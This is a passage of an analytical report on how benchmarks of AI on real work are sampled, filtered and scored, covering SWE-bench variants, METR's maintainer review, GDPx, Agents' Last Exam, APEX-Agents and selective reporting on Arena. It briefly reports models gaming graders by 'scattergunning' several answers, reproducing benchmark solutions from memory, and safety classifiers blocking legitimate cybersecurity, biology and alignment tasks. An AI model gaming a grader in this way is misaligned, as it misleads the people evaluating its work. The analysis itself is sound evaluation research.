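### Why tests of real work disagree

The Remote Labor Index's 15.8% and Epoch's 65% differ partly because the index counts acceptable projects and Epoch counts rubric items. The two results also come from different models, tested months apart.

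A better comparison uses one model and a similar measure. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but on 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. In both cases people compared its work with a professional's, although the index also required work that a client would accept. Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the index mostly requires video, design and sound, and its builders deliberately left out writing. The time limit is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5.5 had up to 24 hours. Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since success did not fall on projects that took humans longer.

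Each result therefore applies only to the population its tasks were sampled from, and the label "real work" does not identify that population. Suppose half of a marketing agency's jobs are like GDPval's and half are like the index's. GPT-5.5's expected rate would be about 46%. If nine jobs in ten were like the index's, it would be about 14%. The agency can find its own mix by counting last year's jobs, but nobody has published such a count for remote work as a whole. A marketplace's records could provide one for freelance jobs if someone counted the jobs before applying the filters.

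## Software tasks taken from real repositories

Open-source software projects keep records that make a good sampling frame. Most store their code in a public *repository*, usually on GitHub, with a dated history of every change. These records help explain why software takes up so much of AI benchmarking. But evaluators can turn only a small part of this history into test tasks, and a change that passes a project's tests may still not satisfy the people who run the project.

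### From a code change to a test task

A change often begins with an *issue*, a written bug report or feature request. A programmer then submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits to the code. The project's *maintainers* review the edits and, if they approve, *merge* them into the project.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this process into a benchmark. A model gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. The result is scored with the automated tests that came with the original pull request. Suppose a calendar program skips 29 February, and the programmer who fixes this also adds a test for that date. The test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it can show whether a model has fixed the bug too. The model doesn't see the test. Other tests check that the model hasn't broken anything that worked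 before.

A pull request can become a task only if the old version of the software still runs and the request includes a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files, then dropped any that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the pull requests collected. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

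*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such filtering process, which started with 29.5 million pull requests and kept about one in 920.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| In a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72% |
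| Software runs and a test switches to passing | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same result in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

Many of the losses in the fifth row happened because the software would not build. An AI agent had to work out how to install each project, and with one attempt per project it succeeded about 20% of the time. Some attempts failed because it chose the wrong version of a tool or needed a password for a private server. When Badertdinov and colleagues gave the agent ten attempts instead of one on a separate set of 103 tasks, its success rate rose from 27% to 63% in one configuration. Many of the missing tasks were therefore lost because the agent had only one attempt, and an evaluator with more money could recover some of them by paying for more attempts.

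### The Kotlin projects

*Skill Issue* (Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev, 2026) uses a different method that keeps a larger share of changes. It takes the current version of a project and undoes one old change, so that tests which now pass start to fail. The method doesn't require a linked issue, because a language model can write the missing description, and the pull request doesn't have to include a test if an existing one fails when the change is undone. In two Kotlin projects, this produced 119 usable tasks from 660 merged pull requests in koog and 131 from 452 in ktor.

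The method also loses tasks, because an evaluator can undo a change only if the code it touched is still there. In a third project, tracy, developers had renamed a package, and only 5 of 203 merged pull requests remained usable. Elsewhere, undoing a change sometimes broke no tests, or so many that the failures no longer isolated that change.

Kozyrev and colleagues warn against using their counts to predict the rate in other projects. Besides covering few projects, their experiments included a project only if it yielded at least 100 tasks, so koog and ktor were partly selected for high yield.

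Undoing changes automatically can also spoil a task. The AI model doing this sometimes removed the line that used a repair but left the repair itself in the code, where the tested model could find it. This happened in 26 of the 280 candidate tasks checked from koog.

The yield also depends heavily on which changes an evaluator starts with. *Change2Task* (2026) reports rebuilding 900 of 1,130 changes (80%) as tasks, but those changes came from collections that other benchmark builders had already filtered. Even so, problems with the software environment eliminated 44 of them.

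### Why the survivors are unlikely to be typical

A yield of 2.5% or 0.1% is a problem because changes drop out for reasons connected to the kind of work involved, rather than at random. Programmers write automated tests for some things much more often than for others, and *SWE-Nexus* (2026) acknowledges that tasks built from a project's tests may underrepresent behaviour those tests don't exercise. The appearance of a web page is hard to test automatically, so changes to it probably drop out more often than changes to a calculation. Badertdinov and colleagues also require each project to run in a single self-contained package, which excludes systems that depend on several services or an external database.

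According to the release notes of an earlier benchmark, cited in *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), requiring tasks to have a clear description and unambiguous tests favours small changes. This makes sense because a programmer can describe a one-line repair completely in a paragraph, while a large redesign involves decisions that people make in meetings or while they work. In Badertdinov and colleagues' final set, the median task changes 34 lines in three files.

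Reweighting can't bring back changes with an inclusion probability of zero, but Dobrovolskii and colleagues try to lose fewer tasks by repairing them. An AI agent attempts each task, other models judge whether a failure was the agent's fault or the task's, and another agent then corrects the tests or adds to the description. The final set has 202 tasks in 13 less common programming languages, and Claude Opus 5.5 solves 81.5% of them. The repairs should make the set more representative, but the team made it less so by preferring larger changes when it had too many candidates and by removing most tasks that a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had solved in all three attempts. Removing those tasks is adversarial filtering, so 81.5% probably understates how often Opus would succeed on ordinary changes in those languages.

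Faulty tasks can distort a capability profile as well as an overall score. Badertdinov and colleagues randomly drew 60 tasks in each of five languages from their set, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of the Python tasks but only 15.0% of the Go tasks. In three attempts, the five models they compared solved between 26% and 34% of the tasks that an AI labeller had marked as clean, but between 4% and 8% of those it had flagged for problems such as unstated requirements. If more of the Go tasks than the Python tasks were faulty, Opus would look worse at Go even if it were equally good at both.

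### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench consists of real tasks, but its scoring differs from the way a project judges real work. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how much this difference matters. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers screened them for clear descriptions and fair tests.

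METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, almost all of which had passed the automatic tests, and decided whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, without knowing which changes were human. They approved 68% of the human changes, although the projects had originally merged all of them, so maintainers evidently disagree with one another or their standards have changed.

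To allow for this, METR divided the approval rates by 68%, so a model whose changes win approval on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rate averaged 24.2 points below the score from the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks and won approval on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

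The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. A rate of 68% from 47 changes has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR left out of its confidence intervals. The adjusted gap would be large at either end of that range, about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

Some of the rejected changes were correct but verbose, or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the original problem, although they had passed the tests. METR found a similar gap under a more lenient standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

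METR stresses that the agents had no chance to revise their work, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments, fix the problems and resubmit. An agent might well do the same if given the comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the gap reflects a basic limit on the models' abilities, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

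The study shows that choosing tasks and scoring them are separate decisions. Suppose a company draws 500 changes at random from its own records, has a model attempt them, and scores the results with automatic tests. The sample would accurately estimate how often the model passes the tests. But if the gap between passing tests and being accepted were as large as the one METR found, the company would accept far fewer of the model's changes than the score suggests. A larger or more carefully drawn sample wouldn't close that gap.

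### Flawed tasks and over-strict tests

Automatic tests can also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and insisted on details that the description didn't mention. One task asks for a program to read a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.
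- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One pull request had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them but tested all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. That is a sensible way to find over-strict tests, but it is likely to miss lenient ones, which would mostly be among the tasks that models pass. The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of all 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

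METR's results seem to conflict with this, but its sample was small and the two organisations used different standards. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a change they would have merged. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject a working solution, whereas METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the change, and they turned down many working solutions for their style.

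If nobody could pass the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests fail without a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the setting from the software's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Public records are easy to sample from, but developers also train models on them. There is no reason to expect the higher scores from memorised answers to cancel out the lower scores from over-strict tests.

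OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Besides the two faults above, the auditors found misleading descriptions and incomplete tests that a partial fix could pass.

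By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from lenient tests, and others may come from memory or lucky guesses about what a test requires.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically to test models. In February it had also called for tasks that experts write privately, and gave GDPval as an example. This should produce fairer tests and fewer memorised answers. But tasks written for a test are a purposive sample, with no known relationship to the changes that programmers make in a year. OpenAI explains that real issues are messy because people wrote them for colleagues, who could ask questions. A benchmark without that mess measures coding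 ability more cleanly but provides less evidence about ordinary software work. To keep the connection to ordinary work, an evaluator could draw recent changes at random from a private repository and pay engineers to correct the tests and review the results. This would cost much more per task than running automatic tests.

### Sampling from records of AI use

Logs of AI use are another possible source of realistic tasks. They contain real requests in the proportions people make them, and no one has to build the tasks. However, people mostly give AI the work they expect it to do well.

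Suppose a team has 100 features to build. An agent would succeed on 90% of the 40 simple ones and 30% of the 60 complicated ones, or 54% overall. The developers can usually tell which is which, so they give the agent 36 simple features and six complicated ones. The logged success rate is 81%. An evaluator could correct this bias only by learning about the 58 features that the developers kept for themselves.

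Two studies of pull requests written by AI agents give some idea of what developers delegate. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, sorted 9,428 of these pull requests from 489 Python projects by topic. The most common topics were documentation, updates to software the project depends on, and tests. Very few pull requests involved licences or handling access tokens. They suggest that developers delegate simple, repetitive work and keep control of changes where a mistake could have serious consequences.

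This fits the argument about selection, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) sorted an overlapping collection of 33,596 pull requests by purpose instead of topic. It found that 43% added features, 24% fixed bugs and only 12% were documentation. Much of the difference probably comes from the categories, since sorting by topic splits new features among many headings, such as user interfaces and cloud services, but keeps documentation under one. Neither study shows what the same developers chose to do themselves, which an evaluator would need to know to measure the selection.

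Both studies show that success depends on the kind of work. Rahman and colleagues report that projects merged 92% of the documentation changes by OpenAI's Codex and 81% of its new features. For GitHub Copilot, the figures were 61% and 38%. A team that gives the same agent a larger share of documentation tasks will therefore see a higher overall success rate.

Merging is also a different standard in these logs from the one in METR's study. Rahman and colleagues found that 90.6% of the pull requests had no review comments, so some maintainers may have merged changes after only a quick look. The logs also leave out any agent work that a developer judged to be bad and discarded before submitting it.

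Logs are also hard to use for measuring progress. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's use of agents into four periods and found no statistically significant change in the chance of a merge. The agents may not have improved, or developers may have given them harder work as they came to trust them, which could keep the merge rate flat even as the agents got much better.

### When developers hold tasks back

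In a controlled trial, the same preference can cause the opposite error. In a February note, METR (2026) describes how this happened in its study of whether AI makes programmers faster. Developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first round, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second round began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

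By then many developers disliked working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them unaided. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

A trial can miss large time savings if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has three tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and a fourth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Using AI on all four would cut the total from 50 hours to 32, a saving of 36%. If the developer withholds the fourth task, the trial finds no saving. Random assignment can't prevent this because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

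Developers who had also taken part in the first round took 18% less time with AI on tasks in the second, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how large. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post that re-analyses the trial, estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. The post deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure, so this is closer to a test of how large a speedup selection could hide than to a best estimate.

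METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to accept the rules. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects it to deter even more of the developers who rely on AI. A third option is to give everyone a fixed set of tasks, which would prevent developers from withholding any. METR would then have to choose the tasks itself, but it could avoid adding its own bias by drawing them at random from the projects' open issues.

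## Agents' Last Exam and GDPx: keeping hard tasks on purpose

If METR drew tasks at random from a project's open issues, most of them would probably be routine. An evaluator who wants to find the limits of the best models would learn little from them. If 5% of a field's tasks are hard, a random draw of 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's public subset, would contain about 11 hard ones. If a model solved about half of those, the margin of error on its success rate for hard tasks would be about 30 percentage points.

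The other 209 tasks stop separating the leading models once those models all solve nearly every task, as had almost happened on GDPval by April 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page shows the same problem with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Mercor, which recruits professionals to build AI tests, made a version with new questions. The five models listed score between 83.3% and 89.4% on the original, but between 47.2% and 73.0% on the new version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scores about 3 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the original and about 10 points lower on the new one. Difficulty may not fully explain these differences, because models could have seen answers to the older, public questions during training.

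### GDPx and the argument from revenue

GDPx is a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a "mistake" to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET's occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that profit most from the strongest models, and they think anyone tracking those models should test them there. They chose 11 fields:

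- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering, cybersecurity and biology
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- AI alignment, and the use of AI to improve AI

They deliberately left out government, insurance and real estate, although real estate is the largest of GDPval's nine sectors.

An investor forecasting AI revenue could reasonably weight tasks by the revenue they might bring in, instead of by jobs or wages. That would justify GDPx's choice of fields, but not its choice of very hard tasks within each field. A law firm might pay for AI mainly because it gets through ordinary contracts quickly, and a test of only the most difficult legal work would miss that source of revenue.

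SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard covers 206 tasks supplied by 14 specialist companies. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. If all tasks counted equally and were scored pass or fail, the margin of error at 12% would be about 4 percentage points, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

Kan and colleagues write that it takes real expertise to make a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, because the task has to be hard for the right reasons. A failure hunter also chooses tasks that models fail, but Kan and colleagues are open about wanting hard tasks, so readers have no reason to mistake 12% for a success rate on ordinary work.

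Some of the low scores reflect blocked requests rather than lack of ability. Kan and colleagues point out that safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous, sometimes stop Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from working on cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, so they publish a second ranking without those three fields. They also call Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity. That judgment is useful to customers, who can't use an ability that the developer has blocked, but it is weaker evidence about which model is most capable at cybersecurity.

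### What a row of zeros can show

On GDPx's finance and legal tasks, nearly every model scores zero. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, an average of about 19 per field. A model with a true success rate of 15% on such tasks would fail all 19 about one time in 20, so a zero is compatible with some ability. Zeros also can't be used to rank the models, because one might have nearly solved several tasks while another made no progress on any.

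A zero is even weaker evidence about legal work in general. Snorkel AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI, also lists results for a legal benchmark called SnorkelLegal on its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. Gemini 4 Argon passes 46.0% of SnorkelLegal's tasks. Both tests are labeled "legal", but their tasks are very different.

Comparisons between GDPx's fields have the same weakness. One company supplied the legal tasks, another the software tasks, and three others the chip design tasks. If the legal company wrote harder tasks, models would look worse at law than at chip design even if they were equally good at both. Comparing scores on routine coding with scores on tricky scheduling makes the same error.

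Selecting tasks that models fail also tends to collect faulty ones. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, 50 of which are impossible because of mistakes in the files or scoring. A model solves 90% of the 950 sound tasks. If the builder removes every task the model solved, 95 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones remain, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 34%. OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed found the same pattern. Expert review reduces the problem, and testing the tasks on human professionals would reduce it further, because a task that some people can finish is at least possible.

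Scores of zero are still useful for tracking progress because they leave plenty of room for improvement and the first few successes will be easy to notice. Until then, partial credit would provide more information.

### How Agents' Last Exam chose its fields and tasks

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tries to cover many kinds of work without giving up hard tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) started from O*NET, as GDPval did, but didn't rank occupations by wages. They had GPT-4o mini read all 1,016 entries and keep the occupations that involve expert computer work with objectively checkable results. Merging variants of the same occupation left 117. They grouped these into 51 subfields and added four newer ones that the official classification lacks. The resulting 55 subfields belong to 13 industry groups.

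Sun and colleagues report that their benchmark covers all 55 subfields, compared with 16 for GDPval and 14 for the Remote Labor Index. The comparison favours their benchmark because they drew up the list of subfields to organise it. A more persuasive result is that 16 major older benchmarks together miss 13 of the subfields.

Professionals supply the tasks by uploading past projects that took them days or weeks. Reviewers reject tasks that take a single action, such as applying a colour filter to a video. They would accept moving a running cheetah into footage of a different race, which requires cutting out the animal, tracking its movement and matching the colours. Like GDPval's screen against simple tasks, this rule excludes much of the work professionals do in an ordinary day.

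By October 2026 the collection had 1,490 tasks from 960 workflows. One workflow, writing instructions for a cutting machine, supplies 18 tasks, each for a different workpiece. A model that can do one of these can probably do many of the others, so the 1,490 tasks provide less information than 1,490 unrelated tasks would.

About 150 of the tasks are public. The team plans to replace these roughly every six months, so that developers can't raise their scores by training on them.

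### Three tiers of difficulty

Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three overlapping tiers, mainly to save money. One attempt at a task costs $3 to $10 on average and can take hours, so they wanted to let other evaluators run only the tiers they need.

- Near-Term has 67 tasks that current models can partly complete.
- Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks and includes at least one from every subfield.
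- Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks, on which most models passed none.

The main measure is the *full pass rate*, the share of tasks on which a model earns full credit. The abstract of the first version of *Agents' Last Exam*, from June 2026, gives an average of 2.6% for the hardest tier. Two of the benchmark's creators put that average below 1% in a talk published on 30 June and transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), as does the paper's October version. The difference is smaller than it looks, because one task in 38 is 2.6%. In the October results for commonly used agent software, four set-ups each passed one task and the rest passed none.

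Newer models do much better. The table gives full pass rates from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard as of late November 2026.

| Model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.7% | 32.7% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.2% | 30.9% | 10.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 44.0% | 22.4% | 2.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.8% | 23.6% | 10.5% | 25.0% |
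| Grok 4.3, in OpenClaw | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have almost the same overall score, but GPT-5.5 does better on the easiest tier and Luna does better on the hardest. A proportional sample with only a few hard tasks would be unlikely to reveal this difference. Even with 38 tasks in the hardest tier, the evidence is weak, because Luna passed four and GPT-5.5 passed one. Opus 5.5 passed six, and its pass rate has a margin of error of about 12 points.

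Partial credit can show differences between systems that pass no tasks. In the October results, neither GPT-5.5 in Codex nor Grok 4.3 in its own software passed any of the hardest tasks, but their average scores were 11.2% and 2.3%. Strict scoring rules can still hide progress. In one music task, Opus 4.7 had to turn a recording into sheet music and a digital file of the notes. It exported the digital file but apparently not the sheet music or a required screenshot, and it got zero before the scoring program compared any notes.

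### Defining "hard" by what models fail

The hardest tier is partly circular. If evaluators call a task hard because current models fail it, those models are bound to score low on the hard tasks. Some of the failures will also have been bad luck, so the same models should do slightly better on a second attempt.

Claude Fable 5 passed none of the 38 tasks in the October results and three (7.9%) on the later leaderboard. Luck may have contributed, but the leaderboard run also cost about two and a half times as much, and extra computing alone could explain the rise. The circularity matters less for models released after the team sorted the tasks.

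Sun and colleagues also used AI models to classify the failures of Opus 4.7. Wrong strategies and abandoned attempts accounted for 47% of them, gaps in knowledge and invented results for 31%, and faulty execution for the rest. The scheme has no category for faulty tasks, so a failure caused by a wrong reference answer would have been counted as the model's mistake. The benchmark's reviewers check reference answers before accepting a task, which should make this less common.

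### Where the tiers give up breadth

The tiers show how performance varies with difficulty, but they can't also show in detail how it varies by field. The hardest tier has 38 tasks for 55 subfields, so at least 17 subfields have no task in it. The Full-Spectrum tier has one task per subfield, so after a single attempt, a subfield such as robotics is recorded as either a complete success or a complete failure.

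In the June talk, one presenter welcomed the possibility of models eventually passing the whole benchmark, because this would mean they could do the work. But a model could pass every task in the hardest tier without attempting a very hard task in a third of the subfields.

The newer version 1.1 has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI counts 19 each in business, computing and health, two in law and one in the social sciences. Solving one more law task would raise a model's legal score by 50 percentage points.

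Sun and colleagues report scores for the broader industry groups. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both did well in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and worst in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that models are less able in some fields and have had less practice with the tools used there, but the education tasks may simply have been harder.

Replacing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the first version and 43.4% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6%. The models didn't change, so the increases don't show progress in AI. Chance differences between the two sets of tasks could be enough to produce them. Running several older models on every new version would let evaluators estimate how much the difficulty had changed.

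### APEX-Agents and difficulty that comes from unclear tasks

APEX-Agents, Mercor's deliberately difficult test of banking, consulting and corporate law, shows the same problem on a larger scale. Brand and Burnham report that the best score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. By late September, Mercor listed Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points.

Mercor had changed the test in between. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they cut the set from 480 tasks to 80 in each of the three fields. Experts then checked that every task had one correct answer, and the team added missing details to the emails and documents that a model can search. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that these clearer specifications raised scores overall, so some of the original difficulty had come from missing information, which is one of the wrong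 reasons for a task to be hard.

The AI grader also changed. The old one checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the response, so models often got credit for giving several different answers to the same question, which Mercor calls scattergunning. The new grader gives such responses zero, which cut some older models' scores by more than 20%.

The published figures don't show how much of the 45-point rise came from better models. Testing Opus 4.6 on version 1.1 would settle much of the question. If it scored 50%, for example, about 20 points of the rise would come from changes to the test and about 25 from newer models.

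The revised tasks can still be hard, because a model has to look for the details. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched emails and messages in only about 15% of their attempts, although their instructions told them that useful information might be there. Kimi K3 succeeded much more often when it did search. This kind of difficulty seems fair, because an employee who ignored the client's emails would also get things wrong.

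Models were also inconsistent. A task can be hard because a model never solves it or because the model solves it only some of the time. GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its attempts, the best result of any model. A firm that plans to delegate work without checking every result should care more about that figure than about the success rate on a single attempt.

### Testing more hard tasks and reweighting the results

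An evaluator can get both an accurate average and a good test of hard tasks. In the example at the start, where 5% of tasks are hard, the evaluator could sort the sampling frame by difficulty, then randomly draw 110 hard tasks and 110 ordinary ones. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error on hard tasks would fall from about 30 points to about 9.

If the model solves 50% of hard tasks and 90% of ordinary ones, its true success rate over the whole field is 88%, but the plain average over these 220 tasks would be 70%. The Horvitz–Thompson correction, applied to these two groups, weights each by its share of the work:

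estimated average = W × h + (1 − W) × r.

Here W is the share of the work that is hard, and h and r are the success rates in the hard and ordinary samples. The price is a slightly less precise average. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(W² × h × (1 − h) ÷ m + (1 − W)² × r × (1 − r) ÷ n),

where m and n are the numbers of hard and ordinary tasks tested. With 110 of each, this comes to 2.7 points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random draw of 220. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary tasks, because they make up 95% of the work and the evaluator has tested fewer of them.

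| Hard tasks | Ordinary tasks | Margin on hard tasks | Standard error of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 (random draw) | About 209 | ±30 points | 2.2 points |
| 60 | 160 | ±13 points | 2.3 points |
| 110 | 110 | ±9 points | 2.7 points |
| 220 | 0 | ±7 points | No estimate possible |

The second row is probably the best compromise for most purposes. It cuts the margin on hard tasks by more than half and barely reduces the precision of the overall average. The last row, which resembles GDPx, drops all the ordinary tasks. Its margin on hard tasks is only about 2 points narrower than the third row's, and no weighting can recover the overall average.

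### The missing share of hard tasks

The correction works only if the evaluator knows W. If the evaluator assumes that 5% of the work is hard but the real figure is 20%, the estimated average is 88% when the true average is 82%. Testing more tasks would make the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

None of GDPx, Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents reports what share of real work is as hard as its hard tasks. For Agents' Last Exam, that share could change the overall result considerably. Suppose a company's work is a mixture of tasks like those in the Near-Term and Last-Exam tiers, and Opus 5.5 has the success rates in the table. The model's average would be about 52% if 5% of the work were like the Last-Exam tier, and about 39% if 40% were. The published 38.2% depends on how many tasks the team put in each tier, and a company has no reason to expect the same mixture.

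Sun and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 on their whole collection and found a higher pass rate than on the public tasks, because the public set includes the entire hardest tier and the private tasks are easier on average. If the public set does include every task in that tier, then the tier makes up 38 of the 1,167 fully checked tasks, or about 3%, compared with about 25% of the public ones.

They call the public set representative because pass rates by industry group had a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets. Groups with high scores in one set tended to have high scores in the other, although scores in most groups were higher in the full collection. An evaluator could use the 3% figure to correct for this, but the result would still be an average over the projects that experts submitted and reviewers accepted, not over a year's work.

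An employer with good records could estimate the share of hard jobs directly by drawing 1,000 past jobs at random and having staff mark the hard ones, without running a model on any of them. If 5% were hard, the margin of error on that share would be about 1.4 points, which would shift the average in the example by only about half a point. The employer could then test a model on 60 hard jobs and 160 others, if the records held that many hard jobs.

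Staff would have to decide what counts as hard before they saw any model's results. Otherwise the "hard" category would be whatever the latest model failed, and it would change with every new model. They could use the hours a job took or the seniority of the person who did it, but the Remote Labor Index results suggest that hours may not match what is hard for models. A poor measure of difficulty would not bias the reweighted average, as long as tasks were drawn at random within each group. But the "hard" group might contain many tasks that are easy for models, and the evaluator would learn little more about the models' limits from the extra tests.

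## Preregistered test protocols

Preregistration records an evaluator's decisions, with a date, before any results exist. Even an evaluator who defines "hard" in advance and draws tasks perfectly at random could still change other decisions after seeing the results, including which models to test, how to word the prompt, how many attempts to allow, which runs to exclude as technical faults, how to score the work and which results to publish.

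Design choices in a test vary widely in how much they affect its scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave models questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU with four different prompts, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. In a safety test that relied on AI judges, the choice of judge was the largest source of uncertainty in the average score, accounting for 44% of the variance. Adding test items doesn't reduce the error from using a single judge, but it does shrink the stated margin of error, so the true value falls outside that margin more and more often.

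### The best of 27

The effect of choosing which runs to publish is easy to calculate. Say a developer has n versions of a model, all equally good, and tests each on its own random draw of tasks. The scores then differ only by chance. If the developer publishes the highest one, it will exceed the true value on average by

expected excess = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n − 1) dx

standard errors. Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score comes out less than x standard errors above the true value. For 27 versions the answer is 2.0.

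| Versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess on 220 tasks at a 50% success rate | Chance that the whole 95% interval lies above the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 points | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.7 points | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.6 points | 72% |

A model that succeeds half the time would therefore appear to succeed about 57% of the time. The last column is more worrying, because checking the margin of error would not alert a reader to the problem. The excess would be smaller if all 27 versions attempted the same tasks, since an easy draw would help every version.

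### Private testing on Arena

The number 27 comes from Meta's testing on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale much like Elo ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*) monitored the site from January to March 2025 and counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Arena didn't publish the scores of unreleased variants, so a developer could test many and reveal one.

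Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to Arena. They didn't have Meta's private scores and couldn't measure how much Meta gained, so they submitted one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

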